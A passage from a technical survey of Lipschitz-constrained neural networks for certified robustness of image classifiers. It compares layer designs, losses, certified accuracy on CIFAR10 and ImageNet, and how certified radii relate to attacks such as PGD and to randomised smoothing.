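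Anil and colleagues proposed activations that sort their inputs. A network with such an activation can compute |x| using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first matrix maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix, (1, −1)/√2, maps this to |x|.

According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained sorting networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. But the proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately extend to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

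The objection applies to ReLU only in combination with separate norm limits on each layer. The Sandwich layer above computes |x| with ReLU, and SLL with W = T = 1 and no bias computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. Murari and colleagues have since proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set.

### Losses that reward a margin

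A network with a constant of 1 can still have tiny margins. Unlike an ordinary network, it also has a limit on how large its margins can be. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their margins can add up to at most √2 D. For D = 1, each image could have a margin of about 0.71. With two classes, the ordinary cross-entropy loss at that margin would still be 0.40, so training would keep pushing for larger margins on images that the network already classifies as well as it can.

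Prach and Lampert therefore add a temperature t to the margin loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues. For two classes, their loss is

t log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)),

where M is the margin of the correct class and m is the margin that training aims for. As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss, which is m − M below the target and zero above it. In their comparison of layers, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, use t = 0.25 and m = 2√2 ε. At ε = 36/255, the target is 0.4. An image on the decision boundary then pulls on the weights ten times as strongly as one with a margin of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

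Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to enlarge every margin at once. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so images with large margins count for less. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR10 but with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.258 with cross-entropy, and 0.275 with cross-entropy plus a reward for large margins. On CIFAR10, however, the annealing loss slightly lowered their larger network's certified accuracy at the largest radius they tested.

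### Computing cost

Prach and colleagues separate a layer's computation on its input from the computation that turns free parameters into valid weights. Training repeats both at every step, but at inference most layers can store the finished weights and skip the second. The table uses their leading terms for a k-by-k convolution with c channels on an s-by-s image. LOT, another orthogonal layer, multiplies V by (VᵀV)^(−½), which it computes with ten steps of Newton's method.

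| Layer | Work on the input | Multiplications to prepare the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1 convolution | none |
| AOL | 1 convolution | c³k⁴ |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | s²c²k² |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | c³k⁴ |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 at inference | proportional to c²k² |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and small matrix products | s²c³ |
| LOT | Fourier transforms and small matrix products | 40s²c³ |

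With 512 channels, 3-by-3 filters and 256 images in a batch, LOT's preparation takes about nine times as many multiplications as the convolution itself. LOT also uses a lot of memory in training, because it works with a full c-by-c matrix at every frequency, where c is the number of channels. SOC's weights take little compute to prepare, but SOC is slow at inference because it cannot store a finished kernel.

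Lai and colleagues' block reflector layer, BRO, needs no iteration. It uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. Reversing twice restores the original, and since W is symmetric, this makes it orthogonal. V can have few columns, so the matrix to invert is small. If V were square and invertible, W would be −I whatever V contained, so it must have fewer columns than rows. A single layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, because its eigenvalues are all 1 or −1. In tests on TinyImageNet, LOT ran out of memory on the two wider networks, while BRO and SOC did not.

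*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrix directly, without the conversion. Each update multiplies the matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is skew-symmetric. Because Δ is small, two to four terms of the exponential series after the identity are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

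LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

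### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The results below are for Euclidean perturbations on CIFAR10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. All figures except the number of parameters are percentages of the test images. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
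| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

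These radii are small. A perturbation of norm 36/255 can change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 steps, but if spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image, it changes each by only 0.65 of a step.

When trained without generated images, the newer networks do not have the highest certified accuracy at every radius. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only network that beats theirs at 108/255, but their table shows that SLL does too. AOL and SLL both have much lower ordinary accuracy.

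Training on generated images raises BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 7.7 points, more than the choice of layer does. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and generated images, and certified accuracy at that radius ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for LOT and Cayley, so the comparison is not perfectly even. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR10.

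The next table covers ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified robust accuracy. LiResNet is an earlier residual network trained with a penalty on the product bound to limit its constant. LipNeXt's two results come from separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
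| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8 points with about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 3 points over earlier work, but BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt at a small fraction of its size. In Hu and colleagues' scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, wider networks kept improving, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

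The large LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors. BRONet takes 10.5 minutes; it is far smaller but needs complex-number arithmetic for its Fourier transforms. LipNeXt is fast partly because it is trained in a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process.

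### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do not fit this scheme because their standard attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant. The layer replaces each token (an item in a sequence) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

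Three tokens of one number each, x, t and −t, are enough to show the problem. The new value of the first token is

(x e^(x²) + t e^(xt) − t e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt)).

Its slope at x = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and grows without bound as the other two tokens move apart. If the tokens must stay in a bounded region, the slope is bounded there, so a local constant still exists.

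Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. Distant tokens then get very little weight, which keeps the slope bounded, but the bound worsens with sequence length. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope has no limit when a token's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the substitutes better suited to stabilising training. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), however, cites two designs meant for certification, a vision transformer based on shifts and a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention.

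### Training with the product bound alone

Kuang and colleagues claim that training with the plain product bound can match or beat the layers derived from semidefinite conditions. They add μ times the product bound to the usual loss. They periodically multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ grows when the bound is too high and shrinks when it is too low.

They also change the activation so that each neuron receives a number z and returns both cos z and sin z. The slopes of these outputs are −sin z and cos z, whose squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and no neuron can be permanently off. It also removes the need for biases, which the product bound does not account for. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, but this cannot be seen from the weights alone when π is a separate bias. When the same function is written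 as a weighted sum of cos x and sin x, both weights are zero, so the product bound is zero too.

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers for ten target Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100 and compared the training loss with that of networks using Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL layers. Their method had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest, up to 16.7. With ReLU instead of the new activation, product-bound training had a lower loss than all four layers only at the three largest targets, and at a target of 10 its loss was eleven times CPL's.

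Kuang and colleagues report training loss, an indirect measure of robustness, rather than certified radii. The loss can be roughly converted to a radius by treating the average as the loss of a single image with one rival class. CPL's loss at a target of 10 then corresponds to a radius of about 0.57, and the new method's loss at 100 to a radius of 0.13. On this estimate, CPL performs best where the certificates are largest. Test accuracies all lie between 98.05% and 98.79%, too close to separate the methods. Kuang and colleagues left sorting networks out of this experiment because those networks took too long to train.

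In a second experiment, with a much stricter limit, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. The networks had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm learned during training. Their method's training error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other constrained networks improved on principal component analysis by more than about half a percent.

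For certified accuracy, the comparison by Lai and colleagues supports the general idea more directly. One of the seven layer types they compared was an ordinary convolution with a penalty on its estimated norm. On CIFAR10 at a radius of 36/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 78.3% for BRO and 76.8% for SLL.

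## Certified radii measured against attacks

The true distance to the nearest change of class lies between the certified radius and the attack distance, so the ratio of the attack distance to the certified radius measures the remaining uncertainty. For network A, with a bound of 2 and an attack that searched only one side, this ratio was 3. The loose bound and the weak attack explained the whole gap, because network A's score falls at a constant rate on the way to the boundary. In most networks this rate varies, which adds a third source of error.

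### Three causes of the gap

Take a single score gap, and let M be its size at the input. Let B be the computed bound on its Lipschitz constant, L the true constant, d the true distance to the change of class and a the attack distance. The certified radius is M/B, and

a / (M/B) = (B/L) × (dL/M) × (a/d).

B/L is the overestimation factor. The quotient dL/M, which we can call the path factor, is the true distance divided by M/L, the distance at which the gap would close if it fell at its steepest rate all the way. The attack factor, a/d, is the attack's result divided by the true distance. With a sound bound, each factor is at least 1. The whole-vector formula uses √2 L and √2 B in place of L and B, which leaves the overestimation factor unchanged.

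Suppose the margin is 1, the bound is 4, the true constant is 2, the true distance is 0.8 and the attack distance is 1. The certified radius is 1/4, and the ratio is

1 / 0.25 = 2 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 4.

A perfect estimator of the Lipschitz constant would change only the overestimation factor, doubling the certified radius to 0.5 and halving the ratio to 2. A perfect attack would reduce the ratio to 3.2 but leave the certified radius unchanged.

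Reducing the path factor requires a different kind of certificate or a different network. If 2 is the global constant, a local constant can help. For instance, if the constant on a ball of radius 1 is 1.4, the path factor falls to 1.12 and an exact local method certifies a radius of 0.71. But for the gap 1 + x + 9 ReLU(x) at x = 0, the path factor is 10 on every ball, and only a method that bounds the scores directly avoids this factor.

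Measuring all three factors requires L, d and a for the same network and norm. Jordan and Dimakis computed L exactly but compared it with other bounds instead of distances. An exact solver for d gives the attack factor, but only the product of the other two.

The ratio of average attack distance to average certified radius can also be much smaller than the ratio for some images. Suppose two images have certified radii of 0.1 and 1 and attack distances of 1 and 1.2. The average attack distance is twice the average radius, but the ratios for the two images are 10 and 1.2, which average 5.6. The ratios between 33 and 69 for Hein and Andriushchenko's kernel classifiers are ratios of averages, so they may not describe a typical image.

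### The attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made a standard test, searches for a misclassified image within a fixed distance ε of the original. Each step moves the perturbed image a short way in the direction that raises the classification loss fastest, then scales the perturbation back to length ε if it has become longer. Attackers usually repeat the search from several random starting points.

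PGD gives a yes or no for each image, so researchers report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy:

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be close at a given ε even when certified radii are far smaller than attack distances. Suppose every image has a certified radius of 0.1 and an attack distance of 1. Both accuracies are 100% at ε = 0.05 and zero at ε = 2. At ε = 0.5, with the same network and methods, certified accuracy is zero and accuracy under attack is 100%.

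Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation, so it gives an attack distance. For an image of class y, its Euclidean version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, f_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ)).

The second term is zero once another class's score reaches that of the original class. A small c favours short perturbations that may fail, and a large c favours success, so the attack searches for the c that gives the shortest successful perturbation.

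AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and another searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth is a random search that uses only the network's scores, so it can succeed when masked gradients cause the others to fail.

### An early comparison on toy networks

In 2018, Weng and colleagues tested several certificates on small MNIST networks with two or three layers and 20 neurons per layer. For ℓ∞, they used Reluplex to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also used attacks to find upper bounds on this distance, Carlini and Wagner's for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and a related attack called EAD for ℓ1.

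Fast-Lin bounds the scores directly, and its certified radii were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true distance. Reluplex computes the true distance, so that factor includes no error from a weak attack. The factor does not apply to the Lipschitz method, Fast-Lip. Fast-Lin's radii were also very close to those from a linear program that took much longer to solve.

Fast-Lip certified larger radii than the product bound, whose radii quickly approached zero as networks got deeper. Fast-Lin handled deeper networks better than Fast-Lip. Weng and colleagues stress that Reluplex was too slow for any practical network. The comparison therefore tests the methods on networks far smaller than the ones people wanted to certify. Both attacks and certifiers have improved since.

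### Lipschitz bounds and other certifiers on the same networks

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *SDP-CROWN*. They ran Lipschitz methods, branch-and-bound verifiers and PGD on nine networks, using Euclidean perturbations of the first 200 test images. They took the architectures from earlier papers but retrained the weights to keep the product bound small.

All the branch-and-bound verifiers in the test build on α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that uses gradient ascent to choose the lines that bound each neuron. β-CROWN adds splitting on neurons, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add linear constraints that exclude some impossible combinations of neuron values. SDP-CROWN is Chiu and colleagues' own method. The table's branch-and-bound column gives the best result from β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. All results are percentages of the 200 images, so half a percentage point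 is one image.

| Network | Radius | Product bound | LipSDP | Branch and bound | SDP-CROWN | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 1.0 | 29 | 30.5 | 41 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 19.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 77 | – | 0 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 39 | 39 | 20 | 49 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 33 | – | 3 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
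| CIFAR10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 36 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 33 | 33.5 | 18 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 31.5 | 46 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 47.5 | – | 6 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

LipSDP certifies at most 2 points more than the product bound. On CNN-A, ConvDeep and the CIFAR10 version of ConvSmall, Chiu and colleagues could run LipSDP only after splitting the network into two-layer pieces, which weakens its bound. But the gain was still only 1 to 2 points on the three networks that didn't need splitting. Training that keeps the product bound small seems to leave LipSDP little room to improve on it.

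PGD finds no adversarial example for many images that neither Lipschitz method can certify. On the dense MNIST network, most of this gap for LipSDP comes from its loose certificate. Chiu and colleagues also ran a full semidefinite relaxation of the verification problem on this network, and it certified 53% of the images. PGD found no adversarial example for 54%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 53% and 54%. The PGD figure is therefore at most 1 percentage point too high, while LipSDP's certified accuracy is at least 22.5 points too low.

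These results do not separate the overestimation factor from the path factor. LipSDP ignores the biases and the location of the input, so the true Lipschitz constant could be well below its bound, in which case a tighter estimator would certify more images. If the bound is already close to the true constant, the score gap falls much more slowly on the way to the boundary than at its steepest, and no Lipschitz constant that covers the whole input space would certify many more images.

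On the CIFAR10 networks, SDP-CROWN certifies 6 to 16.5 points more than the product bound, so that much of the gap between the product bound and PGD is due to looseness in the product bound. The remaining 4.5 to 10 points between SDP-CROWN and PGD could come from looseness in SDP-CROWN, adversarial examples that PGD misses, or both.

The one large advantage of the Lipschitz methods was speed. On one V100 GPU, the product bound took at most 1.2 seconds for all 200 images. SDP-CROWN took between 2.5 and 88 seconds per image, and the branch-and-bound verifiers took between one and five minutes. The full semidefinite relaxation took about 18 minutes per image on the dense network and was too slow for the other networks.

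### Why branch and bound does badly in the Euclidean norm

A product of layer norms can certify more images than a verifier that examines each neuron. On ConvLarge, a CIFAR10 network with about 65,000 neurons, the product bound certified 47.5% of the images and α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Chiu and colleagues attribute α-CROWN's low rate to the shape of the perturbation set. Bound propagation builds its linear bounds from a separate range for each neuron, so it replaces the Euclidean ball with the box around it. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

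A single layer shows the effect. Let the score be

F(x) = −ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2) − ⋯ − ReLU(x_n),

and let x vary in the Euclidean ball of radius 1 around the origin. The lowest value of F is −√n, which it reaches when every x_i equals 1/√n. The Lipschitz constant of F is also √n, so the Lipschitz bound is exact.

Bound propagation notes that each x_i lies between −1 and 1 and replaces ReLU(x_i) with its upper line, (x_i + 1)/2. This gives

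F(x) ≥ −½ Σ_i x_i − n/2.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −(√n + n)/2 on the ball. For n = 100 that is −55, while the true minimum is −10. The n/2 term would be needed only if every x_i could be 1 or −1 at once, as at a corner of the box.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the line and improves the constant. Since ReLU(x_i) − x_i/2 = |x_i|/2, the constant only has to bound half the sum of the |x_i|. That sum is at most √n in the ball, so √n/2 can replace n/2, and the minimum becomes −√n, which is exact. For balls centred elsewhere, Chiu and colleagues derive the constant from a small semidefinite relaxation that needs only one extra number per layer. They prove that the constant improves by a factor of up to √n for one layer and a ball centred at the origin, and rely on experiments for deeper networks.

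The comparison favours Lipschitz methods in two ways. Training had kept these networks' product bounds small, whereas the product bound reached hundreds of millions for the ordinary CIFAR10 networks in Shi and colleagues' tests. The Euclidean norm also puts box-based verifiers at a disadvantage. An ℓ∞ perturbation set is already a box, so bound propagation loses nothing by enclosing it in one, while a Euclidean constant loses a factor of up to √n when converted to ℓ∞. The ranking can change even in the Euclidean norm, as on the dense MNIST network, where branch and bound certified 41% and LipSDP 30.5%.

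### 1-Lipschitz networks

Orthogonal layers with sorting activations can make the Lipschitz bound exact, with an overestimation factor of 1. Any remaining gap between the certified radius and the attack distance arises because the margin shrinks more slowly than the bound allows along the path to the decision boundary, or because the attack doesn't find the nearest adversarial example.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a 1-Lipschitz network with one CIFAR10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2 on the image but changed its prediction at a distance of about 0.07. Its margin therefore fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, and even the exact Lipschitz constant could not have certified a radius above 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, thirty times smaller, but certified a radius of about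 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network failed.

No attack can raise accuracy, so the gap between ordinary and certified robust accuracy limits how loose the certificates can be over a whole test set. Prach and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer for 24 hours each on one A100 processor. For their medium-sized CIFAR10 networks, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was between 10.6 and 13.5 points below ordinary accuracy. The best of these networks, which used the skew orthogonal layer SOC, had an ordinary accuracy of 76.9% and a certified robust accuracy of 66.3%, so its accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius must lie between the two. On Imagenette, a set of larger images in ten classes, the medium network with convex potential layers had an ordinary accuracy of 86.5% and a certified robust accuracy of 82.4%, so its certified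 accuracy is at most 4.1 points below its accuracy under attack.

The range is narrow partly because the radius is small. At a radius of 108/255, the newer LipNeXt, trained without generated images, has a certified robust accuracy of 45.9% and an ordinary accuracy of 81.5%. Ordinary accuracy is almost useless as an upper limit here, and only a strong attack can show how much of the 35.6-point gap comes from real weaknesses in the network.

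In the *SDP-CROWN* experiment, PGD reduced the accuracy of Chiu and colleagues' networks to at most 59.5% at 24/255, so no certifier could have certified more than that. SOC certified 66.3% at a radius 1.5 times as large, a result that a better certifier could not have matched on Chiu and colleagues' networks because they were not robust enough. The comparison does not test one training method against another, because the networks differ in size as well as training, and 200 images leave a sampling error of several points.

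### Networks whose certificate is the true distance

An exact Lipschitz constant does not guarantee an exact radius, even if the slope has the same magnitude everywhere. Suppose a score gap on the line equals 1 at x = 0, falls with slope −1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, rises with slope 1 to 1.5 at x = 1.5, and then falls with slope −1 to zero at x = 3. To the left of x = 0, the gap increases as x decreases. The Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1. The true distance is 3, so the path factor is 3.

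The kink at x = 0.5 causes the loss. If the gradient had length 1 and changed without jumps all the way to the boundary, following steepest descent from x would reduce the gap by exactly the distance travelled, reaching zero after a path of length g(x). The boundary would then be at most g(x) away, and since the Lipschitz bound rules out anything closer, its distance would be exactly g(x). In the example, steepest descent stops at the kink, where the gap is still 0.5.

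Signed distance classifiers satisfy this stricter condition. Brau and three co-authors proposed unitary-gradient networks in 2023 to build them, and Béthune and colleagues used 1-Lipschitz networks to learn signed distances for detecting anomalies. Brau and colleagues state that a score equals the distance to the boundary at nearby points if it is smooth near the boundary and has gradients of length 1 there. The result is local, so it does not cover inputs separated from the boundary by a kink in the score. A strong attack on such a network tests the design directly, because all three factors are 1 for any image whose attack distance equals its certified radius.

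### Local constants beside attack failure rates

Xu and Sivaranjani compared ECLipsE-Gen-Local's bounds with the results of PGD on two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They trained one network normally and the other with an added penalty on the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. Both networks classified at least 98% of the test images correctly.

Xu and Sivaranjani attacked the test images at eight Euclidean radii from 1/256 to 1/2 and recorded how often PGD succeeded. They then computed local Lipschitz constants on balls of the same sizes around 20 random points. At every radius, the network with the penalty had the smaller average constant, and PGD succeeded less often against it. They conclude that the constants track robustness.

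This is weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would rank two networks the same way half the time. The eight radii are not eight separate tests, since the networks are the same each time. Dividing the failure rate by a certified radius also would not show how tight the certificates are, because a failure rate is not an attack distance.

They also computed certified radii for the network with the penalty, whose product bound is 236. The local constants gave an average radius 6.14 times that from the product bound. For an image with a margin of 10, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.030, and 6.14 times that is 0.18. As in Hein and Andriushchenko's comparison of local and global radii, the improvement combines the effects of using a ball and using a better bounding method.

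The overestimation factor is at most the bound divided by the gradient norm at the centre of the ball. A separate test compared these two quantities on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The norm at the centre was 0.0015, while the product bound was about 31 billion. The bounds from the most accurate variant of ECLipsE-Gen-Local fell sharply once the radius of the ball shrank to 1/25, and on the smallest balls they approached the norm at the centre.

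On those balls the overestimation factor is close to 1, but a bound computed on a ball of radius 1/25 cannot certify a radius above 0.04, and the bound is looser on larger balls. The network also had random weights, so its extreme flatness at the chosen point may not carry over to trained classifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one a designer starts with. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise, p_B that of the runner-up, and Ψ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Cohen and colleagues' certified Euclidean radius is

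r = (σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After the transformation Ψ⁻¹, each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The difference between two transformed probabilities therefore has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula.

The formula is exact for a linear boundary. Suppose the base classifier predicts class A for x > 0 and class B otherwise. At a point x > 0, noise leaves the input on the same side with probability p_A = Ψ(x/σ), and p_B = 1 − p_A. The radius is (σ/2)(x/σ + x/σ) = x, which is the true distance to the boundary.

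In practice one has to estimate p_A from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all n votes agree, the largest lower bound on p_A at an error probability of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n). With 100 votes this is 0.933, and the radius is at most 1.5σ. With 100,000 votes it is 0.99993, and the limit rises to 3.8σ. A thousand times as much computation therefore raises the largest possible radius by a factor of about 2.5. Prach and colleagues cite up to 100,000 evaluations per input and rule the method out for real-time use, although they add that it can reach state-of-the-art robustness when combined with a denoising step. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one evaluation, and its certificate does not depend on sampling.

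The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the base classifier does not test it. An adversarial example for the base classifier can lie well inside the radius without contradicting the certificate. A fair comparison between the smoothed classifier and a Lipschitz network uses their certified robust accuracy on the same images and at the same Euclidean radius.

### Figures that do not compare

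Robust accuracies may not be comparable if they use different norms. On CIFAR10, the best accuracy under attack that Brau and colleagues report is 74%, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. That network was trained on adversarial images, with 300 million generated pictures. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, also trained with generated images, has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% and a certified robust accuracy of 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The LipNeXt figure is higher and proven, but its radius is only 0.14, while the ℓ∞ perturbations can have a Euclidean norm of up to 1.74, about twelve times as large.

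The studies above also share no benchmark. Weng and colleagues measured distances on networks with 20 neurons per layer, while Chiu and colleagues measured accuracy at fixed radii on retrained convolutional networks. Prach and colleagues trained their own 1-Lipschitz networks and reported certified accuracy, and Xu and Sivaranjani reported failure rates alongside Lipschitz constants for two small dense networks. Fazlyab and colleagues plotted histograms of LipSDP radii without attack results for comparison. Methods can be compared within each study, but a difference between two studies may come from the networks, the radius or the attack. Running times are also hard to compare because the hardware ranges from a laptop to an A100, and some authors report time per image while others report the time to compute one constant for all images.
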